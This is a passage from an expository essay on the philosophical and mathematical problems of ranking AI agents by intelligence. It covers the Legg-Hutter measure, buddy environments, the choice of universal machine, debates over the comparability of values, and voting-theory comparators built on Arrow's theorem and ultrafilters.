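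Alexander concludes that, when punishments are possible, the relative intelligence of two agents should depend on how risk-averse we are. He adds that risk aversion may have several dimensions. For example, one cautious person may mind only losses, while another minds any variation in the results.

The Legg-Hutter measure excludes this example because its rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it does not avoid the choice. Suppose one agent gets 1 or 0 on the toss of a coin and another gets 0.4 for certain. The first agent has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.4. But if we take the square root of each result before averaging, a common way to model caution, the first agent scores 0.5 and the second 0.63. Extreme caution, which judges agents only by their worst result, gives no ranking over all computable environments, because at least one environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, so every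 agent's worst result is 0.

A defender of the average could reply that if a designer dislikes gambles, the rewards should already reflect that, so the agent with the higher average has achieved the goal better. This seems right for a coin toss within one environment, but it is less convincing for the 4 and the −1, which come from different environments with different goals.

In *Extended Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher David Barack and the AI researcher Andrew Jaegle discuss two agents taken from Crosby and Shevlin. The Resilient Expert does reasonably well on a range of moderately difficult tasks, while the Fragile Genius does brilliantly under a narrow set of conditions. People use "intelligent" as praise for both kinds of agent, but the word's meaning doesn't determine how much brilliance makes up for how much failure.

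### Wide and narrow wins

Adding up values assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same in every environment. In the earlier example, A scores 0.9 and 0.3 and B scores 0.5 and 0.6, so with equal weights A leads by 1.2 to 1.1. If all rewards in the second environment are multiplied by 10,000, the task is the same and both agents act exactly as before, but the totals become 3,000.9 for A and 6,000.5 for B. The rescaling doesn't change the number of environments each agent wins, which is still one.

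In a weighted sum of rewards across environments, multiplying one environment's rewards by some factor has the same effect as multiplying its weight by that factor. Agreeing on weights therefore does not fix how much each environment counts unless people also agree on the units of reward.

Alexander's comparators treat each environment as a voter and ignore margins. Earning 10,000 more than a rival in some environment counts no more than earning 0.00001 more. He defends this by pointing out that every environment has an otherwise identical counterpart with rewards 10,000 times as large, and another with rewards 0.00001 times as large. The size of a margin therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units. Elo ratings in chess similarly depend on wins, draws and losses, not on how decisive a win was.

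Ignoring margins also makes early stopping harmless in some cases. Suppose that no single reward exceeds 1, and that B would earn just as much in every environment if it stopped on reaching a total of r. B then always finishes below r + 1. An agent that beats B can therefore stop once it has r + 1 and still beat B in the same environments as before, though its total reward may be much lower.

But counting wins also ignores the margins, which most people would want to know. If one agent beats another by 0.01 in two environments and loses by 0.9 in a third, it wins more environments but has the lower total reward, and it isn't obvious that counting wins ranks the two agents better than adding up their rewards.

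A compromise is to keep margins but put all environments on a common scale, for instance by dividing each result by the best attainable. The Legg-Hutter cap does not do this, since it allows an environment in which even a perfect agent earns only 0.0001, and such an environment hardly affects the sum. Suppose the best attainable results in the example are 1 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. A's results become 0.9 and 0.5 and B's become 0.5 and 1, so B now leads by 1.5 to 1.4. Dividing by the best result so far, or by a typical person's result, would be equally reasonable and might give another order. Ordinary practice does not decide between these methods, since chess federations ignore margins while examiners add up marks.

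### The Garden of Eden

Even the kind of number used for scores can matter. In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, Alexander and Pedersen describe an environment with one forbidden action. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the start and −1 the first time it takes the forbidden action. All other rewards are 0, so its total is 1 if it never takes that action and 0 if it does.

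One agent takes the forbidden action with probability 1 per cent at every step, and another takes it with probability 99 per cent. The chance that the first has abstained for n steps is 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which is 90 per cent after ten steps and 37 per cent after a hundred. For the second it is 0.01<sup>n</sup>, which is 10<sup>−20</sup> after ten steps. Both chances tend to zero as n grows, so both agents have an expected total of exactly 0.

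To turn this into a result about intelligence, Alexander and Pedersen choose a reference machine that makes all other environments irrelevant to these agents. They allow rewards between −1 and 1, so every environment has a mirror image in which all rewards change sign. The two agents pay no attention to rewards, so whatever they expect to earn in an environment, they expect to lose in its mirror image. If both have equally short programs, the two contributions cancel. On the chosen machine this happens for every pair except the garden, which has a one-bit program, and its mirror image, which has a two-bit program. The score of such an agent is then

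$$\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac14\right)V_{\text{garden}} = \tfrac14 V_{\text{garden}},$$

which is 0 for both agents.

Alexander and Pedersen argue that the tie is wrong, even though each agent will eventually sin with probability 100 per cent. They point out that nobody runs an agent for eternity. Over any finite number of steps, the 1 per cent agent is better. Even over an endless run, an event of probability 100 per cent need not be certain. If both agents use the same random numbers, the 1 per cent agent abstains for ever whenever the 99 per cent agent does, but the reverse does not hold.

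Hyperreal numbers can break the tie because they include infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. The method treats the whole sequence of expected scores after 1, 2, 3 and more steps as a single hyperreal number, instead of taking its limit. The 1 per cent agent's sequence is larger at every step, so its hyperreal score is larger, though both scores are infinitesimal. The method requires environments in which the expected running total always stays between −1 and 1. Each hyperreal score then differs from the real score by at most an infinitesimal, so hyperreal scores can separate agents that tie in real numbers but never reverse an order that the real numbers give.

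Using hyperreals adds a parameter, the choice of a free ultrafilter. Two sequences might overtake each other forever, with one larger at even steps and the other at odd steps. The ultrafilter determines which is larger overall by fixing in advance which infinite sets of steps count as a majority. Different ultrafilters can order the same two sequences differently.

Discounting would also break the tie. If each reward loses a tenth of its weight per step, a later punishment no longer cancels the initial reward, and the values in the garden become 0.92 and 0.10. Any other discount factor between 0 and 1 gives the same order. Alexander and Pedersen admit that the paradox could count as evidence for discounting, and reply only that Legg and Hutter had good reasons to avoid it. They also admit that the machine is contrived, but conjecture that similar ties exist on familiar machines, where the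 sums are too hard to calculate. The 1 per cent agent has a strong case for ranking higher because it is ahead over every finite run, but this does not show that intelligence requires hyperreal numbers, since ordinary discounting gives the same order.

### Where the agent ends

A ranking can also depend on what counts as part of the agent. Suppose Ann reaches her destination on nine trips out of ten with her notebook and on three out of ten without it, while Ben, who keeps no notebook, reaches his on six. Ann ranks above Ben only if the notebook counts as part of her.

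The formal model works equally well whether the notebook is treated as part of the agent or part of the environment. If it is part of the agent, it belongs to the rule that turns histories into actions. If it is part of the environment, writing in it is an action and reading it is an observation.

Barack and Jaegle argue that intelligence, which they define as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, always belongs to an "agent-in-context", a system that includes the agent and parts of its surroundings, and not to the agent alone. They adapt three cases from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, eventually finds a museum in Manhattan because the regular street grid limits where he can go wrong. Notto has the same disease but carries a notebook, and he gets there much more reliably. Wotto, also ill, has lost his phone in the woods and cannot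 find his car. The notebook helps to explain why Notto does better than Otto, and the street grid explains why Otto does better than Wotto.

Barack and Jaegle argue by analogy with a battery, a wire and a socket, which together can light a bulb, though no one or two of them can. Similarly, they infer that if a supposedly intelligent system fails at a task as soon as its surroundings are removed, we have drawn its boundary too narrowly.

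Barack and Jaegle raise a serious objection to their own view. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant, so it is unclear why a notebook should be part of the navigator. They answer that the system should include only aids that matter for particular types of task. Otto needs oxygen for everything he does, so oxygen stays outside the system, while the notebook belongs inside. They do not claim that this rule is always adequate. It seems to exclude language, which helps people with almost every type of task, yet they list language among the things that a context may include.

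They infer from their thesis that intelligence is incommensurable, meaning that any measure of it is relative to an agent and a context. They compare Fred, a master toolmaker of the Stone Age, with George, who presses buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools with less effort and would beat Fred on any modern test, but he would do badly on a test of the skills Fred needed to survive. Raising both from infancy in George's world would not give a neutral comparison, because some traits behind Fred's success, such as his willingness to submit to a long apprenticeship, might be useless there.

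This is weaker than claiming that comparison is impossible. Barack and Jaegle accept that Otto with a notebook is more intelligent than Otto without one, relative to a measure such as how often he reaches his destination. They also accept that one can compare two agents-in-contexts across many tasks by choosing weights for the tasks. In their view, the Legg-Hutter sum is coherent but measures performance at one particular task, that of doing well on the sum itself. A change of circumstances does not always create a new agent-in-context. If it did, Otto in the morning could not be compared with Otto in the evening. Some features of a context may vary while others must stay fixed, but Barack and Jaegle do not say which.

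Everyday judgements do not supply a general rule. Examiners take away a candidate's notes but not her glasses, which suggests a distinction between aids that replace an ability and aids that let a candidate show it. But many aids, such as a calculator in a physics exam, do some of both.

The formal model also assumes that the line between agent and environment is fixed. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the duality problem. In the model, the agent is not part of the universe it tries to model, and nothing that happens there can damage or alter it. Real agents can lose their notebooks and their memories. The post describes a proposal by Orseau and Ring that makes the agent part of the state of the universe, for instance as the state of a computer that controls a robot. However, the author finds this framework too general without some restriction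 on how that universe behaves, and that restriction would also have to be chosen.

### Computing time and cost

In the Legg-Hutter model, the environment waits for as long as the agent thinks, so a planner that needs an hour for each move and earns 0.9 would rank above one that needs a second and earns 0.7. If the agents had to move every minute and a missed move earned nothing, the fast planner would rank higher. Legg and Hutter's measure gives higher scores to agents that learn from few observations, but it doesn't count how much computation they use between observations.

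*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* calls this the efficiency problem and notes that the agent need not even be computable (AIXI is not). It credits Orseau and Ring with a remedy: run every agent as a program on a fixed machine that must produce an action in each cycle. One can then look for the most intelligent program up to a certain length. This requires choosing the machine, the time per cycle and the maximum length.

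Legg and Hutter deny that efficiency is part of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They would even accept an impossibly large table of ready-made answers as highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments. Hibbard is convinced by the AI researcher Pei Wang's argument that limited resources are essential to a definition of intelligence. He cites an estimate that the universe holds at most 10<sup>90</sup> bits and has performed at most 10<sup>120</sup> elementary operations. François Chollet counts other kinds of resource, namely prior knowledge and experience.

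The rat example is a good argument against dividing achievement by the resources used, but not against time limits. A person who took a year over every decision would fail at most of what people use intelligence for, however good the decisions were. A time limit accounts for this without raising the rat's score for having a small brain. But someone still has to choose the limit, and the two planners swap ranks depending on whether it is a minute or a day.

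## What can be said without choosing weights

Dominance and equal weights both avoid these choices, but neither reliably ranks agents over all computable environments. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment considered and better in at least one, as A and B both did against C in the opening example. Over all computable environments, no agent dominates another, and giving every environment the same weight can make every agent tie.

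### Buddy environments

Leike and Hutter prove their dominance result, Theorem 18, by supposing that an agent ρ dominates an agent π and then constructing an environment in which π does better.

If ρ does better than π anywhere, the two must act differently at some point while some reward is still at stake. So there is a history that both agents can reach and after which they take different actions. Call the step at which they part k. Leike and Hutter then define a "buddy environment" for π:

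- before step k, it produces the observations and rewards of that history, whatever the agent does;
- if the agent's action at step k is the one that π takes, every reward from then on is 1;
- if the agent takes any other action at step k, every reward from then on is 0.

Both agents earn the same before step k. From step k onwards, π earns everything and ρ earns nothing. With geometric discounting, the rewards from those steps carry a share γ<sup>k−1</sup> of the total weight, so π's value is higher by that amount and ρ does not dominate π. If γ is 0.9 and k is 11, the difference is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35.

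The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its program stores only one finite history and one action. AIXI has buddies, and so does an agent that does nothing. Hutter proved in 2002 that no agent dominates AIXI. Theorem 18 shows that this is true of every agent, so it is not a reason to rank AIXI above the others.

Buddy environments are hard to exclude on principle, even if they seem contrived. They have only finitely many internal states, so limiting the environment's memory does not remove them all. Neither does a preference for short programs. Suppose two agents differ in their first action, one choosing 0 and the other 1. The first agent's buddy gives a reward of 1 forever if the first action is 0, and nothing otherwise. The second agent's buddy does the reverse. These are about as simple as an environment can be if actions are to matter. Buddies need long programs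 only when the agents act alike through a long and irregular history.

### A machine for either order

Hibbard's Proposition 1 provides a universal machine on which any chosen environment outweighs all the others together. If we choose a buddy environment, we can put either of two agents first. This is a derivation from the two results, not a theorem in either paper. It assumes that

- the agents are deterministic, and there are finitely many actions, observations and rewards;
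- rewards lie between 0 and 1, and both 0 and 1 are possible;
- every environment uses the same discount weights, which add up to 1;
- the agents act differently after some history that both can reach, and the weights from that step onwards add up to some g greater than 0.

Let μ be π's buddy, and let g be the amount by which π's value in μ exceeds ρ's. Applying Proposition 1 to μ with ε = g/2 gives a machine that ranks π above ρ. As in the coin game, a gap of 2ε is enough to guarantee this order.

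If we start from ρ's buddy instead, the same steps give another universal machine, on which ρ ranks first.

Both machines can be close to an ordinary one. If γ is 0.9 and the agents first act differently at step 11, putting four extra zeros in front of every ordinary program is enough. If they first act differently at step 101, eighteen zeros are enough.

The argument also works under slightly weaker assumptions. If the agents choose actions at random, the buddy environment can reward an action that π takes with higher probability than ρ does. If total reward is capped at 1, as in Legg and Hutter's version, the environment can give whatever reward remains under the cap after the history.

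If every universal machine is admissible, no agent ranks above any other on the strictest reading of "non-arbitrary". The only pairs that can be compared are those that tie because they behave alike wherever their actions can affect reward. An agent that learns quickly and one that never moves are unranked. Someone who admits fewer machines may well find that this pair has the same order under all of them, but then has to say which machines to admit and why.

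### Equal weights

Nobody can give equal weights to an infinite list of environments, so Hibbard works with a finite one. His environments are finite-state machines, each with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state, observation and reward for every state and action. A given number of states allows only finitely many such tables, so each can have equal weight.

Hibbard also requires that an environment never return to a state it has left and not run out of states before the test ends. He then proves that every agent gets the same score, which is the plain average of the possible rewards. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 0.5. The result adapts Wolpert and Macready's (1997) no-free-lunch theorem that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all finite environments.

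The smallest case has one state, two actions (left and right) and two possible rewards (0 and 1). This gives four environments: neither action earns 1, only right does, only left does, or both do. Going left earns 1 in two of the four environments, and so does going right.

Adding a second step in a new state, which has its own four assignments, makes sixteen environments. An agent that goes left at the first step and receives 1 can rule out eight of them. But each action yields 1 at the second step in four of the eight that remain, so what the agent has learned about its environment doesn't help it choose its second action.

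In his general proof, Hibbard takes any state and action and matches each environment with others that differ only in the reward for taking that action in that state. The agent behaves identically in all of them until it reaches that state, and it never returns there to use what it learned. Across all the environments, each possible reward therefore occurs equally often at every step. The result does not depend on how the measure weights early and late rewards, or on how much it favours environments with many states.

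The condition on repeated states is essential. Suppose the agent faces the same state twice, so that left and right pay the same at the second step as at the first. Consider three agents that all go left first. The learner repeats an action that paid and switches if it didn't. The contrarian switches if the action paid and repeats it if it didn't. The third agent always goes left. Their average rewards per step are:

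| Which actions pay | Learner | Always left | Contrarian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only right | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

Equal weights now rank the three agents, and in a sensible order, because the first reward is a guide to the second.

Hibbard grants that a ban on repeated states may seem artificial, but he argues from the second law of thermodynamics that the universe never returns exactly to an earlier state if an irreversible process is always under way somewhere. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. Under equal weights this resemblance is useless, because environments where similar states give similar rewards get no more weight than environments where they give different rewards. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure has to weight environments so that agents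 can predict the future from the past.

This requirement is well founded and rules out equal weights, but it doesn't determine which regularities should count for most. If 80 per cent of the weight on the sixteen two-step environments goes to the four in which the second state gives the same rewards as the first, and the other 20 per cent is spread evenly over all sixteen, the learner scores 0.6 and the contrarian 0.4. If the 80 per cent goes instead to the four in which left and right exchange their rewards after the first step, the scores are reversed. The past is equally informative in both cases. With a longer lifetime, a cleverer agent could work out which of the two patterns holds and outscore both the learner and the contrarian, but it would still have to guess some patterns before others.

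Weighting all environments equally also requires deciding what counts as one environment. Two different tables can describe exactly the same behaviour, because nobody observes an environment's states directly. Hibbard counts tables, and he points out that this implicitly gives more weight to behaviours that many tables describe. One could instead count each behaviour once.

### Fewer environments

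Dominance can again rank some agents if the set of environments is restricted enough. For example, suppose no reward is negative and skipping a turn always earns 0. Then Alexander's agent that stops early never earns more than the agent it copies in any environment, so it never ranks above the original, whatever the weights. No buddy environment can reverse this order, because it would have to reward the agent that stops for skipping turns, which the rules forbid.

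It follows that stopping later can raise an agent's rank but never lower it. An agent that stops at a total of 0 skips every turn, so it is the early-stopping version of every agent and ranks last or joint last. On one of Leike and Hutter's machines, by contrast, doing nothing came within ε of the top.

Most pairs remain unranked, however. If two agents press different buttons at some point, each does better in an environment that rewards only its own choice of button. The restriction also excludes all situations in which stopping is wise, such as a casino in which the player is ahead. Excluding an environment gives it a weight of zero, which needs as much justification as any other weight.

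Another restriction is to exclude environments where mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter mention ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can see the current state and can always reach any other. An agent that maximises expected reward over this class, and looks further and further ahead as it ages, eventually does about as well as possible in every environment in the class. This holds even with a dogmatic prior. The buddy environments above are not in the class, because they reward or punish one action for ever. So if we judge agents only by what they eventually earn, this agent does at least as well as any other and better than one that never learns. But this standard, like the average over an endless run, does not measure how quickly an agent learns.

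### Three accounts of a hard comparison

Perhaps one should not expect to rank every pair of agents. In 1975, Hans Kamp, who works on the meaning of natural language, asked whether Smith is cleverer than Jones if Smith is less quick-witted but much better at solving mathematical problems.

One might answer that "cleverer" is incomplete, meaning that neither Smith nor Jones is cleverer and they are not equally clever. Or "cleverer" may be vague. In that case, either one of them is cleverer or they are equally clever, but it is a borderline matter which, as it can be whether a man is bald. Or the answer may depend on context, so that Smith is cleverer when the conversation is about hiring an engineer and Jones is cleverer when it is about hiring an interpreter.

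Kamp thought that neither "Smith is cleverer" nor "Jones is cleverer" is true until someone decides how to weigh the two abilities. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, call this a tradeoff argument and also find it in work on pain, inequality and probability. Its premises are that one of the two could be cleverer only if some particular way of weighing the abilities were the right one, and that nothing singles out any such way.

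This doesn't yet exclude a tie. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to do that. In Ruth Chang's version, based on an example by Joseph Raz, a career as a clarinettist is neither better nor worse than a career as a lawyer. If the two were equally good, raising the clarinettist's salary by ten dollars would make the musical career better. It seems reasonable to deny that it would, so the original careers were not equally good. The opening example follows the same pattern, since the improved A still did not dominate B.

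Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, holds that things that have value, including such careers, are never incomparable. She thinks there are more ways to compare things than people commonly suppose, and that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. But a relation of that kind would not complete a ranking.

### The case for completeness

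Dorr and colleagues argue that every comparative in natural language is complete. Their principle, Comparability, is that if x and y are each at least as F as themselves, then x is at least as F as y or y is at least as F as x. The opening condition excludes things to which the adjective does not apply. The number five, for example, is not at least as blue as anything, even itself. Many philosophers reject Comparability, but according to *Consequences of Comparability*, also by Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, linguists who study comparatives widely assume it.

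Part of their evidence is that people readily infer from "Smith isn't as clever as Jones" that Jones is cleverer than Smith. If Smith and Jones were incomparable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. Yet the inference seems valid, even when the adjective depends on many things or is made up. People don't reason this way about relations that really are incomplete. For example, nobody infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that the computer is part of the carburettor.

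An opponent could say that anyone who compares two things takes for granted that they are comparable, so the premise already contains what the conclusion needs. Dorr and colleagues test this with "if" sentences, because an assumption behind a plain statement remains when the statement is put after "if". Someone who says "If Sue stops smoking, she will feel better" takes for granted that Sue smokes. But suppose one student's paper is better written and another's is more accurate. A teacher can say "even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" without assuming that the two papers are comparable.

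Their other main argument starts from what they call Strong Monotonicity, the inference that if Jones is clever and Smith is not, Jones is cleverer than Smith. This trivial-sounding inference causes serious trouble for incompleteness. A long row of agents resembling A could run from hopeless to excellent, each slightly better than the one before in both environments. One agent in the row, x+, would be the first that counts as intelligent, and the agent just before it is x. If tradeoffs make agents incomparable, there should be some agent y, strong where these two are weak and weak where they are strong, that is incomparable with both.

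But y either counts as intelligent or does not. If it does, it is more intelligent than x. If it doesn't, x+ is more intelligent than y. Either way, y is comparable with x or x+. This would happen wherever the boundary of "intelligent" fell, even though the tradeoffs at the boundary are no easier than elsewhere in the row.

A defender of incompleteness could accept that no two incomparable agents fall on opposite sides of this boundary. But the same inference works for "very intelligent", "extremely intelligent" and "one of the most intelligent". Each expression would add another such boundary, and speakers can shift the boundaries freely. With enough boundaries, no incomparable pairs are left. To avoid this conclusion, the defender would have to say that an intelligent agent need not be more intelligent than one that isn't intelligent, which is very hard to believe.

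Dominance isn't a counterexample to Comparability, though it looks like one. If Hilary is more interested in mathematics than Logan but less interested in physics, neither is at least as interested in every subject as the other. Dorr and colleagues reply that "at least as interested in every subject" makes a separate comparison for each subject and is not the comparative form of a single adjective, so it can fail in both directions. "Does at least as well in every environment" has the same structure. A theorist may stipulate that "more intelligent" means "dominates", as logicians stipulate that one claim is "stronger" than another if it implies the other and not the reverse. But "more intelligent" is then a technical term, and if it leaves some pairs of agents unranked, that is no evidence that the ordinary comparative does too.

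### Vagueness and context

If Comparability is right, the tradeoff and small-improvement arguments must both contain a mistake. Dorr and colleagues think the mistake is taking vagueness for incompleteness. When people say that a man with thinning hair isn't bald but isn't not bald either, they mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, which is not a contradiction. Likewise, "neither is cleverer, and they aren't equally clever" may mean only that neither is definitely cleverer and they aren't definitely equally clever. Dorr and colleagues note that defenders of incomparability often hedge in this way, writing that there is "no answer" or that the matter is "perhaps not clear".

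The standard for calling two things equally good may also vary with context. A hiring committee can truly say that two candidates have equally good CVs, even though one more term of teaching would have improved either CV, because the committee is using a coarse standard on which small differences don't count. The small-improvement argument may rely on a coarse standard for the premise that neither career is better, then switch to a fine one for the premise that ten dollars makes a career better. Its premises are not all true on either standard.

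Chang objects that hard comparisons do not feel like borderline cases. She argues that one may settle a borderline case of "bald" either way, but that after listing the acceptable ways to settle a hard comparison, one still faces the question of which to choose. Dorr and colleagues answer with two series of careers, each of which improves step by step. People are at a loss about exactly where the good careers begin in much the same way as they are about comparisons between the two series, and "good career" is plainly vague. This is a fair reply, since the cut-off for a good career seems no more a matter of free choice than a hard comparison does.

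Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, answer the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defend the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* challenges the small-improvement argument but finds versions with huge improvements more promising. Deep Blue and a rat provide such a case for intelligence. It is unclear which is more intelligent, and it would hardly be clearer if Deep Blue played chess a hundred times faster. A coarse standard cannot explain this, because the improvement is not small. Vagueness still can, but only if "more intelligent" is vague over a very wide range.

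The appeal to vagueness implies that one of the three possible answers about Deep Blue and the rat must be true, although nobody could find out which. Dorr and colleagues accept this, and say it is no more incredible than the claim that a single cent can separate a good career from one that isn't good. They also assume that even a vague claim is either true or not, which some philosophers of vagueness deny. On balance, the inferences they cite are better evidence about the word "more" than intuitions about hard cases, which vagueness explains at least as well as incompleteness does.

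Even if completeness holds, it does not determine how to rank agents. Another obstacle, which Hedden and Nebel examine, is that the dimensions of a concept may come on different types of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as places in a chess tournament. An interval scale also gives meaningful ratios between differences, as Celsius does for temperature, and a ratio scale adds a true zero, as with length. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that no method of combining dimensions on different types of scale satisfies a set of plausible conditions. Treating every dimension as only an order throws away information, and turning orders into numbers, for instance by counting how many rivals each agent beats, is arbitrary.

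Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on too strict a view of how measurement limits the ways dimensions can be combined. Their reply removes an argument that overall comparisons are impossible. It does not supply a method for making such comparisons, and they suspect that no single method suits all concepts.

On one theory of vagueness, which the linguist Ewan Klein applied to "clever" in 1980, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Suppose that each acceptable way of making "more intelligent" precise is a weighting of environments. Every weighting gives a complete ranking, so for any two agents, it is true that one is at least as intelligent as the other. This holds even if some acceptable weightings favour A and others favour B, in which case it is neither true nor false that A is more intelligent. Only the comparisons on which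 all acceptable weightings agree are definitely true, and they form a partial ordering.

It follows from Theorem 18 and Proposition 1 that if the weights from every universal machine were acceptable, no agent would be definitely more intelligent than any other. But ordinary speakers have no doubt that a healthy adult is more intelligent than a rat. They must therefore be excluding many machines, including any that gives half of all the weight to an environment that rewards whatever the rat does first. These exclusions settle the comparison between the adult and the rat, but not the one between Smith and Jones.

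## Treating environments as voters

A comparator doesn't need weights. Alexander has each environment vote for whichever of two agents earns more total reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. The comparator then needs only a rule for deciding the winner from the votes. If the agent with more votes wins, the comparator can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. This rule also fails for an infinite list of environments, because both agents may get infinitely many votes.

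### Finitely many environments

Suppose three agents earn these rewards in three environments:

| Agent | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 3 |

As in the earlier example of a non-transitive comparator, Q beats P, R beats Q and P beats R, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not specific to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions on a voting rule in their standard form. With agents as the candidates and environments as the voters, they are:

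- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result however the environments rank the agents.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every environment puts one agent strictly above another, so does the result.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single environment gets its way whenever it puts one agent strictly above another.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of two agents depends only on how the environments rank those two.

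By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two candidates and finitely many voters. Majority voting fails only the social ordering condition. Ranking agents by one chosen environment fails only non-dictatorship. Alexander had already ruled that method out, because an agent that blindly repeats another's recorded actions would tie with the agent it copies.

Alexander applies the theorem slightly differently. His candidates are three verdicts on a given pair of agents: A is more intelligent, B is more intelligent, or they are equal. An environment in which A earns more ranks the verdict for A first, "equal" second and the verdict for B last. For a single pair, having finitely many voters is not a problem. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of voters always gives a ranking if the candidates can be arranged in a line so that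 each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite, in either direction. The three verdicts form such a line, with "equal" in the middle. The problem arises only when the verdicts on different pairs have to be consistent with one another, which they are not for P, Q and R. Alexander notes that the votes on different pairs constrain one another, so there might be rules that Arrow's theorem doesn't cover, though he thinks they would be hard to find.

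Black's result also applies to agents if they differ in only one respect. For example, suppose they differ only in how long they explore before settling on a strategy, and each environment has an ideal exploration time, with rewards falling on either side of it. With an odd number of environments, majority voting then ranks the agents without cycles. But agents generally differ in many respects.

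Another option is to give up independence and use the Borda count, which awards each agent a point for every rival it beats in each environment. Suppose agent F beats agent G in three of five environments, so F leads by three points to two. A third agent, H, then joins, finishing last in those three environments and behind G but ahead of F in the other two. F now has six points and G has seven, so G overtakes F although both act as before. Alexander considers it an advantage of his comparators that adding an agent never changes the order of the others.

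One could also keep independence and relax social ordering, so that two agents who each tie with a third need not tie with each other. Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules left are those in which some group of voters decides when it is unanimous and each member has a veto. If every environment belongs to the group, the rule is close to dominance. Over all computable environments, almost every comparison would then face a veto from at least one environment.

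Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the Legg-Hutter sum, because the sum uses the sizes of rewards. Arrow excluded such information because it "seems to make no sense", in his words, to add one person's utility to another's. Adding rewards always gives a ranking, but the ranking again depends on the scale chosen for each environment. P, Q and R each earn 6 in total. If the rewards in the first environment are ten times as large, P comes first with 33, and the same change in the second or third environment puts Q or R first.

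### Infinitely many environments

Arrow's theorem assumes finitely many voters. In *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* (1972), Kirman and Sondermann show that with infinitely many voters, some rules meet all of Arrow's conditions, and every rule that meets the conditions other than non-dictatorship corresponds to a mathematical object called an ultrafilter. Taylor argues in *Ultrafilters and the Infinite* (2009) that the theorem is in many ways more natural with infinitely many voters, because it seems paradoxical only when applied to finitely many.

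An ultrafilter specifies which sets of voters are large enough to win an election. Number the environments 0, 1, 2 and so on, and call a set of them winning if its votes settle the result. The winning sets form an ultrafilter if they meet four conditions:

1. The empty set is not winning.
2. A winning set is still winning after more environments join it.
3. For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is winning.
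4. If two sets are winning, the environments they have in common also form a winning set.

The first three conditions are what one would expect of an election, but majority voting violates the fourth. Among three voters, the first and second form a majority, and so do the second and third, but the one voter they share does not. Alexander and Pedersen explain that the fourth condition is meant to make comparisons transitive. If A beats B throughout one winning set and B beats C throughout another, A beats C in every environment the two sets share, so transitivity requires those shared environments to be enough for A to win.

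With finitely many environments, the four conditions always produce a dictator. By repeated use of the fourth condition, the environments common to all winning sets form a winning set, which cannot be empty. So at least one environment, d, belongs to every winning set. The set of all environments except d is therefore not winning, so by the third condition d wins alone, which makes it the dictator.

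This argument fails for an infinite list, because there may be infinitely many winning sets and the fourth condition covers only finitely many at a time. An ultrafilter is free if no single environment wins alone. Leaving out any one environment then leaves a winning set, so by the fourth condition leaving out any finite number does too, and no finite set wins. For many other sets, the conditions don't determine whether the set wins. For example, either the even-numbered environments or the odd-numbered ones must win, but the conditions allow either.

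Alexander's comparator uses a list of environments and an ultrafilter, which determines which sets of environments are winning sets. One agent is more intelligent than another if the environments in which it earns more reward form a winning set. The two are equally intelligent if the environments in which they tie form a winning set.

Exactly one of these verdicts always holds. Suppose neither the set of environments where A earns more nor the set where B earns more is winning. By the third condition, the set where A does not earn more and the set where B does not earn more are both winning. By the fourth, their intersection, the set of ties, is also winning. Two verdicts can never both hold, because the corresponding sets share no environments. The fourth condition would then make the empty set winning, which it is not.

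The comparator is also transitive. If A is more intelligent than B and B is more intelligent than C, then A earns more than B in one winning set of environments, and B earns more than C in another. The environments common to both sets also form a winning set, and A earns more than C in each of them. Adding any other environments in which A earns more than C still leaves a winning set, so A is more intelligent than C. The same argument works for equality.

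Suppose the list repeats the three environments from the table forever. The copies form three groups, and exactly one group is winning. The ranking is P, R, Q if the copies of the first environment win, Q, P, R if the copies of the second win, and R, Q, P if the copies of the third win. This removes the cycle, but only because two thirds of the environments no longer have any influence. In the ranking P, R, Q, for instance, P is above Q although Q earns more in two of the three environments. Each of the three rankings is correct for some free ultrafilters and wrong for others.

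### Teams of agents

Alexander is more interested in theorems that hold for all of these comparators than in any one of them. His agents and environments are deterministic, meaning they never act at random. His main theorems are about teams.

In the simplest kind of team, the first observation, which is a whole number in this model, determines which member acts. If it is even, the team of A and B acts as A would from then on, and if it is odd, as B would. According to Alexander's Proposition 13, if A is more intelligent than A′, and B is more intelligent than B′, then the team of A and B is more intelligent than the team of A′ and B′.

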